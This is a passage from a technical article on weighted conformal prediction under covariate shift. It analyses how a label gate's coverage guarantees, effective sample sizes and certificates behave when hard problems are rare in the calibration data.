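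The developer can account for the scores by estimating the variance from the calibration data. With weights w̄ᵢ that sum to 1 and a threshold τ̂ at level 1 − α, the estimate in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* amounts to the sum of w̄ᵢ²(1{Sᵢ ≤ τ̂} − (1 − α))², where 1{Sᵢ ≤ τ̂} is 1 if the score is within the threshold and 0 otherwise. Dividing α(1 − α) by this sum gives an effective size of 21 in the base case.

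This estimate is useful only with scores from several hard problems. In the harsher variant with one hard problem, the threshold equals that problem's score, so no hard score lies above it. The estimated effective size is then 36, whereas the large-sample formula gives 2.1.

### The tail average of the weights

The average weight A depends on which labels the sets miss, but its largest possible value depends only on the weights. A reaches that value when the misses fall on the share α of the target with the largest weights. It then equals the average of v over that share, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) after a measure of extreme losses in finance.

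*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) replaces the largest weight, B, with CVaR in finite-sample certificates for a single threshold. Older bounds treat a calibration set of m problems as if it had m/B, while the new bounds depend mainly on m/CVaR. In the paper's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of the target. This makes B 21, but the CVaR at α = 5% is only 5.2, so every 1,000 calibration points have an effective size of 192 instead of 48.

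CVaR does not help in the base case. Hard problems make up half of the target, so the worst 10% are all hard problems and the CVaR is 50, the same as the largest weight. The CVaR falls below the largest weight only when the heavily weighted problems make up less than α of the target. The next table keeps the weight of a hard problem at 50 and α at 10%, and varies the share of hard problems in the target.

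| Hard share under Q | Hard share under P | m/B | m/CVaR | m/K² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base case) | 1% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 20 | 39 | 294 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 20 | 170 | 676 |

The results improve down the table because marginal coverage is a weak guarantee. If only 1% of the batch is hard, the sets can miss the true label on every hard problem and lose just one percentage point of coverage. The developer can be confident about average coverage over the batch without knowing anything about the hard problems. In the last row, a calibration set of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing no hard problems.

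### How quickly the error shrinks

With equal weights, the error in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many checked problems. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* proves that the weighted distribution of scores keeps this rate if and only if K² is finite, provided the scores vary under the target. K² can be finite even when the weights have no upper bound. For example, if a feature follows a standard normal distribution in the calibration set and its mean is shifted by one standard deviation in the target, K² is about 2.7.

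In the earlier example, where the chance of a check is proportional to tractability t, K² is only just infinite, and the error shrinks like √(log m/m), slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√m. If the chance is proportional to t², the probability of a weight above s falls like s^(−3/2). The error then shrinks roughly like m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many checks, or sixteen times as many if the chance is proportional to t³.

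In the t² and t³ cases, the errors also stop following a normal distribution. A handful of the largest weights dominate the sum however large the calibration set is, so the errors approach a stable law, which has much heavier tails. This result also assumes that, among problems with extreme weights, the score is unrelated to the exact weight. In the paper's simulations of a shift with the same tail as the t² case, using calibration sets of 250 to 16,000 points, the spread of the coverage error shrank as the set size to the power −0.36, compared with the predicted −0.33.

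The direction of the large errors depends on the score of the heavily weighted problem. A score above the threshold raises the threshold, so the sets grow and the gate defers more, while a low score lowers it and the gate accepts too much. For 90% coverage and the t² tail, large errors are more likely to make the sets too large than too small unless more than about 96% of the extreme problems have scores within the threshold. A label gate will therefore usually err towards deferral, but the direction could reverse if the overseer happens to do well on the least tractable problems.

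These results assume the true ratio v is known. Estimating it adds error, but reusing the calibration inputs to fit the classifier can cancel part of the sampling noise. In one simulation with a correct parametric model for the ratio, the variance (times m) was 0.147 with the true weights. With estimated weights, it was 0.248 when there were a quarter as many unlabelled target inputs as calibration inputs, 0.160 with equal numbers and 0.138 with four times as many. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to get, so there is little reason to use only a few. A bootstrap estimate of the variance must refit the weights for each resample, because holding them fixed leaves out the error in estimating them.

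Could a cleverer way of choosing the threshold avoid the cost of K²? Pournaderi proves that it could not, as long as the rule uses a single threshold for all problems. For any such rule, even a randomised one that knows v exactly, there is a distribution of scores for which coverage differs from its target by at least

0.177 × √(K²α(1 − α)/m)

with probability at least one quarter. The proof starts from two score distributions that are hard to tell apart from calibration data. It moves some scores from below the threshold to above it, and moves more of them where v is large. Those inputs are rare in the calibration set, so the change is difficult to detect there, but they are common in the target, where it has a large effect on coverage.

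In the base case, the bound is about 0.8 percentage points, far below the standard deviation of 6.5. It is more useful for showing how the error grows with K² than for estimating the error's size. The theorem also requires m to be at least B²/(4αK²), which is about 250 in the base case and 2,500 in the harsher variant, so it does not apply to the harsher variant with 1,000 checks. The theorem does not cover a rule with separate thresholds for easy and hard problems, but the hard threshold would still have to be set from the same ten hard scores.

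### Sample sizes in importance sampling

Statisticians have studied these weights for decades in importance sampling, which uses weighted draws from one distribution to estimate an average over another. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews results in which K² determines both a sufficient and a necessary sample size for estimating bounded quantities. Coverage is bounded, so these results support using m/K² as a first check.

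*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) argues that sample sizes based on variance are often far too large. It proves that a sample of roughly exp(D) is necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log v over the target. Suppose the samples are counts of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The required sample size is then about 3,700, with a wide margin on either side, compared with 2.8 million based on the variance.

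That result needs log v to stay close to its average over the target, which is false for two bands of very different weight. In the harsher variant, exp(D) is about 16, but a developer would have to check 1,000 problems on average to find one hard one. Their separate theorem for rare events fits better. To estimate the weight of the hard band with a small relative error, the sample must be much larger than one over the hard share under P, which is 100 in the base case and 1,000 in the harsher variant. (*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes a remaining gap in this theorem with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.)

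The divergence D also gives a larger effective size. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) divides m by the exponential of the divergence between the weights and equal weights. In the base case this gives 199, compared with 39.6 from Kish's formula. I would use the smaller figure for a label gate, since even that is too high when the hard problems have the highest scores.

### When the calibration set contains no hard problem

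Every effective sample size that a developer computes from the calibration weights has the same limitation. In the harsher variant, the result depends on how many hard problems the 1,000 checks happen to include.

| Hard problems found | Probability | ESS | Largest share of the weight | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 37% | 4.0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 18% | 4.5 | 33% | 1.50 |
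| 3 | 6% | 5.3 | 25% | 2.00 |

When the calibration set has no hard problems, all its weights are equal and the ESS is at its maximum of 1,000, even though the set contains no data on half of the target. A rule such as "proceed if the ESS is above 100" would therefore reject a calibration set with one, two or three hard problems but accept one with none.

Chatterjee and Diaconis found a similar fault in a common test for importance sampling, which tells the user to stop sampling when the estimated variance becomes small. They prove that, for any tolerance, the test will very probably pass by some sample size that does not depend on the two distributions, although an accurate estimate can require an arbitrarily large sample. The sample size in the proof is enormous, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle, but the flaw also appeared in practice in their coin example, where the estimated standard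 deviation stayed small while the actual error was large.

They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, with 1% as a possible cut-off. In the base case, each hard problem has 5% of the weight, so the calibration set fails. In the harsher variant, the average over repeated calibration sets would be about 26%, which is a clear failure. But a developer has only one calibration set, and if it contains no hard problems, the largest share is 0.1%, which is below the cut-off.

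They also give a counterexample to their own test, in which the calibration distribution is uniform over N points and the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of them. With N = 1,000, that point has a weight of 500.5 and the others have a weight of 0.5, which almost exactly matches the weights in the harsher variant. For samples much smaller than N, the largest share will usually be small even though the estimate is badly wrong.

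Another diagnostic estimates how heavy the unseen tail is from the observed weights. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 95 of them in a sample of 1,000. Its shape parameter k is larger for heavier tails, and the variance of the weights is infinite once k reaches 1/2. When their estimate of k exceeded 1/2, the ESS of the raw weights was highly unreliable. In the tractability examples, k is 1/2 if the chance of a check is proportional to t, 2/3 for t² and 3/4 for t³.

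Vehtari and colleagues originally recommended a warning when the estimate exceeds 0.7. The published version of their paper (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) made the limit depend on the sample size. The loo package's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* gives the limit as 1 − 1/log₁₀(m), or about 0.67 for 1,000 points. The t² example is right at this limit. A high estimate is a useful warning even when the weights have an upper bound, because weights with a finite variance can behave at a given sample size as if their variance were infinite (posterior package, *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, 2025).

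The fit needs weights that vary continuously, such as those from a classifier. With two bands, the 95 largest weights in the base case would be ten values of 50 and 85 values of 0.505, which no smooth curve describes. The fit also cannot detect a separate group of hard problems if the calibration set contains none of them.

The mean weight, which should be close to 1, is more helpful. A value of 0.50 means that half of the target is missing. The developer must compute the mean before rescaling the weights to add up to 1, because rescaling makes it the same no matter how much is missing. The mean is less useful when the missing group is small. If the missing problems made up 5% of the target, the mean would be about 0.95, which is easy to mistake for chance variation.

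A better check computes K² in two ways, as the mean of v² over calibration inputs and as the mean of v over target inputs. In the harsher variant, where the calibration set has no hard problems, the rescaled calibration weights give a K² of 1. But half of the target inputs are hard, with a true weight of 500, so the target inputs give a K² of about 250. Weights estimated by a classifier would not reproduce the 250 accurately, but the target estimate would still be very large. If the two estimates differ by a large factor, the developer should disregard the ESS from the calibration set and look at which target inputs have the largest weights.

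## When the guarantee holds only because the gate defers

Weighted conformal prediction returns a set of every possible label when a problem's weight is too large relative to the calibration weights. This vacuous set always contains the true label, so it counts towards coverage. A label gate can therefore meet its coverage target on hard problems by deferring every one of them.

### The condition for an infinite threshold

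Let W be the sum of the calibration weights, so that a new problem x puts a share v(x)/(W + v(x)) of the total mass at infinity. The threshold is infinite exactly when

v(x)/(W + v(x)) > α.

The condition depends only on the weights, not on the overseer's answer or its confidence. Solving for v(x) gives a limit of Wα/(1 − α), so with W = 1,000 and α = 10%, every problem with a weight above 111 gets a vacuous set.

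The table shows what happens in the running example as α changes, with hard problems still scoring higher than easy ones.

| Calibration set | α | Mass at infinity for a hard problem | Threshold for a hard problem | Coverage of hard problems | Coverage over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10% | 4.8% | ninth-lowest of the ten hard scores | 82% | 91% |
| Base case | 5% | 4.8% | highest hard score | 91% | 95% |
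| Base case | 4% | 4.8% | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| Harsher variant, one hard problem | 10% | 33% | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| Harsher variant, no hard problem | 10% | 50% | infinite | 100% | 95% |

The rows with perfect coverage of hard problems are the ones in which the gate accepts no hard labels.

A finite threshold may not help much either. At α = 5%, each hard calibration score has 4.8% of the mass, the same as the point at infinity, so none of them can lie above the threshold. If the overseer gave the right answer a probability of only 4% on one of the ten hard calibration problems, the threshold is at least 0.96, and every candidate with a probability of 4% or more stays in the set. Suppose the overseer's probabilities for a new hard problem are 85, 10, 3 and 2%. The first two labels stay and the gate defers, whereas it would have accepted with the threshold of 0.7 from the first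 example.

Randomisation can remove labels even when the threshold is infinite. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) studies a version of the method with coverage of exactly 1 − α. When the mass at infinity exceeds α, this version drops, with probability α divided by that mass, all labels that score above every calibration score. In the harsher variant with one hard problem, the probability is 30%. A random draw would then decide whether the gate accepts a hard label that looks clearly best, which is a poor way to choose training data.

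### How many hard problems a finite threshold needs

With the weights used to derive the ESS formula, which add up to 1, each checked hard problem has a weight of q/n_hard, and so does a new one. The mass at infinity is then q/(n_hard + q), which is at most α when

n_hard ≥ q(1/α − 1).

The number of easy problems has dropped out. Rounded up, the formula gives these minimum counts:

| Share of the target | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
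|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The minimum applies separately to every band that has its own weight. At α = 10%, one checked problem is enough only for a band that makes up at most 11% of the target. In the three-band example, the open-ended band has one checked problem but makes up 30% of the target. A new open-ended problem therefore has a mass of 300/1,300, or 23%, at infinity. This exceeds α, so the gate defers every open-ended problem.

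These counts are only enough to make the threshold finite, so a developer should plan for more. If the weights are fixed likelihood ratios, whether the threshold is finite also depends on how many hard problems the calibration set happens to contain. At α = 5% in the base case, nine hard problems are enough, but only about two in three calibration sets of 1,000 problems have that many. Drawing 1,200 problems raises the chance of a finite threshold to about 95%. In the harsher variant, finding the five hard problems required at α = 10% would take about 5,000 checks on average.

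### Coverage of the finite sets

Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction*, separate vacuous sets from the rest. Let F be the probability that the threshold is finite, over random calibration sets and test inputs. Vacuous sets always cover, so

coverage = (1 − F) + F × (coverage of the finite sets).

Every miss comes from a finite set. If the overall miss rate is at most α and a fraction F of the sets are finite, the miss rate among finite sets is at most α/F, and their coverage is at least 1 − α/F. At α = 10%, this lower bound is 80% when half of the sets are finite and 50% when a fifth of them are. If no more than a tenth are finite, the bound is zero or negative, so the guarantee does not ensure any coverage among them.

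Ying and colleagues also prove an upper bound that exceeds the lower one by a term of order 1/(F√m), provided the weights have a finite second moment. So with a large enough calibration set, the coverage of finite sets really is this low, close to 1 − α/F. With few hard problems it can be much higher, because the threshold moves in large steps. In the harsher variant with one hard problem, F is one half, yet the finite sets cover every easy problem.

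The three-band example shows how deferral can hide a shortfall. Suppose the overseer was confident and right about the one checked open-ended problem, which therefore has a low score. At α = 10%, the thresholds then give the following coverage.

| Band | Share of the batch | Threshold for a new problem | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | finite, above all easy scores | 100% |
| Hard, short answer | 20% | sixth-lowest of the nine short-answer scores | 60% |
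| Hard, open-ended | 30% | infinite | 100% |

Average coverage is 92%, comfortably above the target. Coverage is 89% among the finite sets and 60% among the hard problems whose labels the gate might accept. The open-ended problem's low score lowered the threshold for short-answer problems, while new open-ended problems added 30 points of coverage but no usable labels.

Ying and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation. They drew test inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and calibration inputs from the same distribution with its mean shifted by up to 6. The outcome followed an S-shaped curve with a little noise, and the score was the absolute error of a model fitted to separate data. They aimed for 90% coverage with 10, 50 or 100 calibration points and repeated each setting 10,000 times.

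Average coverage stayed above 90% throughout. As the shift grew, more prediction intervals ran from minus infinity to plus infinity, and coverage among the finite intervals fell below 90%. The drop appeared larger with fewer calibration points. At the largest shift, K² is about 55, so even 100 calibration points have an effective sample size below 2.

A second experiment used the same test distribution, but its 100 calibration points had a mean of −3 and a smaller spread.

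| Standard deviation of calibration inputs | Average coverage | Share of finite intervals | Coverage of finite intervals | Lower bound, 1 − α/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 41.2% | 87.5% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 73.3% | 88.4% | 86.4% |

Judged by average coverage, the first calibration set looks better than the second, even though it overlaps less with the target and gives a usable interval less than half the time. Coverage of the finite intervals is also an imperfect measure of quality. When Ying and colleagues fitted the model to noisier data in a related simulation, the finite intervals covered more often, but only because they were longer.

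### Gates that test each label

Some gates skip prediction sets and test each proposed label directly. The hypothesis is that the overseer's label is wrong, and the gate accepts the label if a p-value is small enough to reject that hypothesis. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, developed a weighted version for choosing cases with a high unknown outcome, such as molecules that bind to a protein. For a label gate, the outcome is whether the label is right. With one of the scores they tested, the p-value for a new problem x is

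p(x) = (weight of the wrong calibration labels in which the overseer was more confident + v(x)) / (W + v(x)).

If the gate accepts labels with p(x) ≤ α, the probability that a label is both wrong and accepted is at most α. But p(x) can't fall below the mass at infinity, v(x)/(W + v(x)), even if the overseer is more confident in the new label than in any of its mistakes on the calibration set. A hard label's p-value is therefore at least 4.8% in the base case and 33% in the harsher variant with one hard problem.

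To limit the error rate among accepted labels, a gate needs a stricter cut-off. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all n labels and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/n. It then accepts the k labels with the smallest p-values, so the cut-off is α times the share of the batch that the gate accepts. In the base case, a hard label can pass only if the gate accepts at least 48% of the batch at α = 10%, or 95% at α = 5%. In the harsher variant with one hard problem, no hard label can pass at either level, because the cut-off never exceeds α and every hard label's p-value is above 10%.

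The same limit affects small unweighted calibration sets. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tested gates for the reasoning of seven language models, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. With n₀ wrong calibration answers, the procedure accepts either nothing or at least a share 1/(α(n₀ + 1)) of the batch. For 25 wrong answers and α = 10%, that share is 38.5%. With α set to each model's own error rate, the procedure accepted nothing in 74% of trials on average. A hard label in the base case is slightly worse off than the example with 25 wrong answers, because its minimum p-value is 1/21, the same as with 20 wrong answers.

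The method of Huang and colleagues uses only the wrong calibration labels for comparison, and weighting it would greatly raise the minimum p-value. If the overseer got 20 of the easy calibration problems and one of the hard ones wrong, these 21 labels would have a combined weight of about 60, and the minimum for a new hard label would be 50/110, or 45%. Their correction for the overseer's overall accuracy loosens the cut-off, and a weighted form would loosen it just enough to cancel this increase, so the gate would still have to accept 48% of the batch.

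Benjamini–Hochberg's usual finite-sample guarantee also may not apply after weighting, because it relies on a form of positive dependence between p-values that Jin and Candès show weighted p-values can violate. The procedure still controlled the error rate in all their experiments. For a finite-sample guarantee, they propose weighted conformalized selection, which gives each label its own cut-off and then removes some of the labels that passed. These cut-offs are also at most α, and the second step only removes labels, so the method can't accept a label whose minimum p-value is above α.

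Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) call this limit "resolution collapse" in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*. They examine the standard remedy, which multiplies v(x) in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. The p-value can then be arbitrarily small, but for the most convincing hard label in the harsher variant, it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 33%. With a 5% cut-off, the gate would accept that label 15% of the time.

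They prefer to smooth the weighted calibration scores into a continuous curve and read the p-value from its tail. This avoids both the minimum and the random draw, and it detected anomalies in cases where the standard p-values gave no detections. However, it gives up the finite-sample guarantee, as they state. Smoothing would be a poor choice for hard labels, because the curve's tail would still depend on one or two hard scores.

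Switching from p-values to e-values does not help either. An e-value measures evidence, with larger values meaning stronger evidence, and its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. The weighted e-values in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) cannot exceed (W + v(x))/v(x), the reciprocal of the smallest possible p-value. This limit is 21 in the base case and 3 in the harsher variant. The e-value counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg requires an e-value of at least 1/α, or 10 at α = 10%, even when the gate accepts the whole batch.

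### Weighted risk control at the limit

Conformal risk control replaces coverage with the average of a bounded loss that never rises as the rule gets stricter. For a label gate, the loss could be 1 if the gate accepts a wrong label and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a weighted version that chooses, for each new problem x, the least strict setting λ at which

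(v(x₁)L₁(λ) + … + v(xₘ)Lₘ(λ) + v(x)B) / (W + v(x)) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration problem i and B is the largest possible loss. The term v(x)B treats the new problem as having loss B, a worst case that plays the same role as the mass at infinity in conformal prediction. If no setting satisfies the inequality, the method uses the strictest setting, where a label gate defers everything.

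With B = 1, this happens under the same condition as before, v(x)/(W + v(x)) > α. In the base case with α = 10%, the total weight of losses can be at most 105. The new hard problem takes up 50, and the remaining 55 is enough for one wrong hard label and nine wrong easy ones in the calibration set. In the harsher variant with one hard problem, the limit is 150, but the new problem alone has a weight of 500. Rescaling the loss to make B smaller changes nothing, since α has to shrink in proportion.

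### Deferral as a signal and as a cost

Ying and colleagues defend vacuous sets as the correct response to missing data, and return the infinite interval wherever there are no calibration data. Protein designers face a similar problem because they look for sequences unlike those already measured. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) observes that conformal sets grow as designed proteins move away from the training data, which matches the intuition that predictions should become less certain. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) use set size to choose design algorithms that balance high predicted fitness against uncertainty.

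A label gate that defers hard problems for this reason is at least safe, since it adds no unsupported labels to the training data. But a vacuous set shows only that the calibration data are too sparse, and doesn't help decide which hard problems most need an expert. Two hard problems with the same weight get the same vacuous set even if the overseer is almost certain about one and guessing on the other.

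The gate also saves no work on the problems that take longest to check. In the harsher variant, it sends all 50,000 hard problems to the slower check, which would take 25,000 hours at half an hour each. If nobody can do that work, the deferred problems drop out and the developer trains only on easy ones. The developer could have gotten the same result by accepting the labels on easy problems and collecting no hard calibration problems.

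The most useful number to report alongside coverage is the share of target inputs in each difficulty band that have a finite threshold. The developer can compute it from the weights alone, without new labels. The developer should also report the share of labels the gate accepts in each band and how many labels are wrong in a random sample of those accepted. For the harsher variant with one hard problem, the report would show 100% coverage, finite thresholds for all easy problems but no hard ones, and no hard labels accepted.

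Balaji recommends the same practice for certificates, which state that the error rate among accepted answers is below a target. If a procedure issues a wrong certificate in at most a fraction δ of calibration draws, and issues any certificate in a fraction F of them, the guarantee ensures only that at most δ/F of the issued certificates are wrong. In one simulated setting with 78 calibration problems and δ = 10%, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In every setting, at most 0.3% of all draws produced a wrong certificate, far below the guaranteed limit. Most of the failures were mild, with error rates typically exceeding the target by 4 to 12% of its value.

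A developer can also estimate F, the share of finite thresholds, before running any checks. Ying and colleagues show that F is at least the share of the target with a weight of at most mα/(2 − 2α), multiplied by the probability that the mean calibration weight falls between 0.5 and 1.5. With m = 1,000 checks and α = 10%, the weight limit is about 56. In the base case, the weights of hard problems are just below this limit, and the bound on F is above 99%. In the harsher variant, their weights are far above it, and the bound is 46%, close to the true value of one half.

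## When coverage falls below target without warning

Coverage can fall below 1 − α even when every threshold is finite and the gate accepts labels at a normal rate. This is harder to notice than a gate that defers every hard problem. The cause may be software that omits the new problem's weight, an unlucky calibration set, or an error in the estimated weights.

### Leaving out the new problem's weight

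Weighted conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each new problem, because it places that problem's weight at a score of infinity. A common simplification leaves this weight out. It divides each calibration weight by the sum W of the calibration weights and takes the smallest score at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α. This self-normalised threshold is therefore the same for every new problem. Pournaderi calls it the natural object in practice, and Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, define weighted conformal prediction by it.

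The simplified version, which omits the extra point at infinity, has no exact marginal guarantee, even when all the weights are equal. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives an example with ten calibration points and α = 10%. The self-normalised threshold is the ninth-lowest score, which covers a new point with probability 9/11, or 82%. Including the extra point would make the threshold the tenth-lowest score and raise coverage to 10/11, or 91%.

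The full method at level 1 − α gives the same threshold as the self-normalised method at level (1 − α)(1 + v(x)/W), or an infinite threshold if that level exceeds 1. For a hard problem in the base case, this raises the level from 90% to 94.5% and moves the threshold from the eighth-lowest to the ninth-lowest of the ten hard scores. If the self-normalised method is run at 90% instead, its sets cover 8/11 of new hard problems, and coverage over the batch is 86% rather than 91%.

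In the harsher variant with one hard calibration problem, the adjusted level is 135%, so the full method returns every label. But the self-normalised threshold stays finite however little data there is. The table shows the results at α = 10%, where hard problems still score higher than easy ones.

| Hard problems found | Probability | Full method, for a new hard problem | Self-normalised threshold | Coverage over the batch with the self-normalised threshold |
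|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | infinite | 900th-lowest easy score | 45% |
| 1 | 37% | infinite | the one hard score | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | infinite | higher of two hard scores | 83% |
| 3 | 6% | infinite | highest of three hard scores | 88% |

Averaged over all calibration sets, the self-normalised threshold covers about 67% of the batch, although the developer asked for 90%.

The result in the first row doesn't require every hard problem to score higher than every easy one. Suppose α is 5%, the calibration set contains no hard problems, and some hard problems score as low as easy ones. The threshold then fits the easy problems and misses the true label on 5% of them, but it might miss it on 60% of hard ones. The overall miss rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%, more than six times the 5% target. The calibration weights are again all equal, so the developer gets no warning from them.

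For large calibration sets, the omission hardly matters. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* proves that, when K² (the mean squared weight) is finite and the scores are continuous, the difference in coverage between the two versions shrinks faster than the sampling error. But the harsher variant has the precision of only about four equally weighted problems, so a large-sample result is no help there. A developer who wants a single threshold can instead place the largest weight of any target input at infinity. This threshold is at least as high as the full method's for every problem, so the guarantee holds, but one extreme input can make it infinite for the whole batch.

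### Why about half of all thresholds undercover

Even with exact weights and the new problem's weight included, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows that the error in a threshold's coverage, multiplied by √m, approaches a normal distribution centred at zero. A large calibration set is therefore about as likely to give a threshold that covers too little as one that covers too much. The weight at infinity raises coverage slightly, but by much less than the spread between calibration sets. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, with exact weights and four sizes of shift, 48 to 53% of the self-normalised thresholds undercovered.

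The base case is small enough to solve exactly. Only the hard scores affect the threshold, and they have equal weights, so coverage of hard problems follows a Beta distribution, as it would without any shift. The results below are for a calibration set with ten hard problems.

| Coverage over the batch | Full method (ninth-lowest hard score) | Self-normalised (eighth-lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 38% of calibration sets | 68% |
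| Below 85% | 15% | 38% |

The developer sees one threshold and has no way of telling from the calibration data which kind of set produced it.

### Certifying a single threshold

The developer can protect against an unlucky calibration set by running the method at a stricter level, 1 − α + γ, with γ large enough that coverage falls below 1 − α for at most a share δ of calibration sets. This is called a training-conditional or PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. An earlier bound by Pournaderi and Xiang contained an unknown constant, so developers couldn't compute γ from it. Pournaderi's newer argument avoids the constant and uses only one concentration inequality, a bound on how far an average of independent terms deviates from its expectation.

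1. Let q be the score below which a share 1 − α of the target's true labels fall. It is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the calibration set.
2. If the threshold covers less than 1 − α of the target, it lies below q.
3. The calibration problems with scores up to the threshold carry at least a share 1 − α + γ of the weight, by construction. The problems with scores below q therefore carry at least that share too.
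4. Let Uᵢ = vᵢ(1{Sᵢ < q} − (1 − α + γ)), where 1{Sᵢ < q} is 1 if the score is below q and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the sum of the weights turns step 3 into the statement that the average of the Uᵢ is at least zero.
5. The Uᵢ are independent and have mean −γ, because weighting by v turns averages over P into averages over Q. Undercoverage therefore requires their average to exceed its expectation by at least γ.

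Earlier proofs required control of the weighted distribution of scores at every threshold simultaneously. This proof requires it only at the fixed score q, and the sum of the weights needs no separate treatment. The bound also applies to the full method, because its thresholds are never lower than the self-normalised threshold.

If no weight exceeds B, each Uᵢ lies in an interval of length B. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability of undercoverage to exp(−2mγ²/B²), so a sufficient inflation is

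γ = B√(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the Uᵢ, which is small when α is small. It gives

γ = a + √(a² + 2Bα(1 − α)log(1/δ)/m), with a = 4B log(1/δ)/(3m).

With B = 4, α = δ = 5% and 5,000 checked problems, the Bernstein inflation is 1.9 percentage points, so the developer would run the method at 96.9%.

When γ reaches α, the level reaches 100% and every set contains every label. For B = 4 and α = δ = 5%, Pournaderi reports that a usable certificate needs at least 9,600 calibration points with Hoeffding's inequality and 1,100 with Bernstein's. The Bernstein requirement grows in proportion to B, so in the base case, where B is 50, it is about 1,100 × 50/4 = 13,750 checked problems, of which roughly 138 would be hard. The Hoeffding requirement grows in proportion to B² and is about 1.5 million in the base case.

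Pournaderi's sharper version of the Bernstein bound uses K² and the tail average of the weights (CVaR) as well as B. CVaR equals B in the base case, so the main term hardly changes, but the smaller terms improve enough to reduce the requirement to about 6,250. A developer needs to know K² and CVaR to use this version. Certifying these values from unlabelled calibration inputs was hard in Pournaderi's example, because the subgroup made up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and half of a sample of 10,000 contained only 2.5 of its members on average. Both quantities are also averages of v over target inputs, and a label gate has plenty of those, but the accuracy of an estimate made this way depends on the accuracy of v.

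These certificates are conservative because they hold for any distribution of scores. Pournaderi estimates that the Bernstein inflation amounts to about 2.5 standard deviations of coverage, when 1.65 would be enough for 95% confidence if the errors were exactly normal. However, a less conservative formula would not help a developer with 1,000 checks. Suppose the threshold in the base case is the highest of the ten hard scores, the largest finite value it can take. At α = 10%, the batch is undercovered whenever that score covers less than 80% of hard problems. This happens for 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of calibration sets, so no finite threshold can meet δ = 5%.

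A developer who tries several values of α and keeps the one that accepts the most labels needs a coverage guarantee that holds for all of them at once. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* provides one using a bootstrap. The bootstrap multiplies each calibration problem's contribution to the coverage error by a random normal number, records the largest standardised error over all the values of α, and repeats this many times. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the inflation. The inflation stays bounded however many values the developer tries, but the guarantee is exact only in the limit of large calibration sets.

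### Rejection sampling and weighted tests

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park et al., 2021) instead turns the calibration set into a smaller one that needs no weights. The method keeps each calibration problem with probability v(xᵢ)/B. The kept problems are independent draws from the target distribution, and their number is binomial with mean m/B. The method then chooses the smallest threshold for which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the miss rate, an exact confidence limit for a binomial proportion, is at most α.

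In the base case, rejection sampling keeps all ten hard problems and about ten of the 990 easy ones. Even if none of these twenty scores above the threshold, the 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is 14%. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 29 retained problems, or about 1,450 checks on average, and lowering it to 5% requires 59, or about 2,950 checks.

Park and colleagues also give a simpler method that does not use individual weights. Since no kind of problem is more than B times as common in the target as under P, the target's miss rate is at most B times the miss rate under P. The developer can therefore calibrate on the unweighted problems with a tolerance of α/B. This works well in the base case, where the highest scores all belong to hard problems, but in general it produces very large sets. In simulations with rare, heavily weighted inputs, Pournaderi found that these sets were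 mostly 1.7 to 2.3 times as wide as those from the uninflated weighted threshold.

| Certificate in the base case, α = δ = 5% | Checked problems before any finite threshold is possible |
|---|---|
| Weighted threshold, Hoeffding | about 1.5 million |
| Weighted threshold, Bernstein with B | about 13,750 |
| Weighted threshold, Bernstein with K² and CVaR | about 6,250 |
| Unweighted calibration at α/B | about 3,000 |
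| Rejection sampling | about 2,950 on average |

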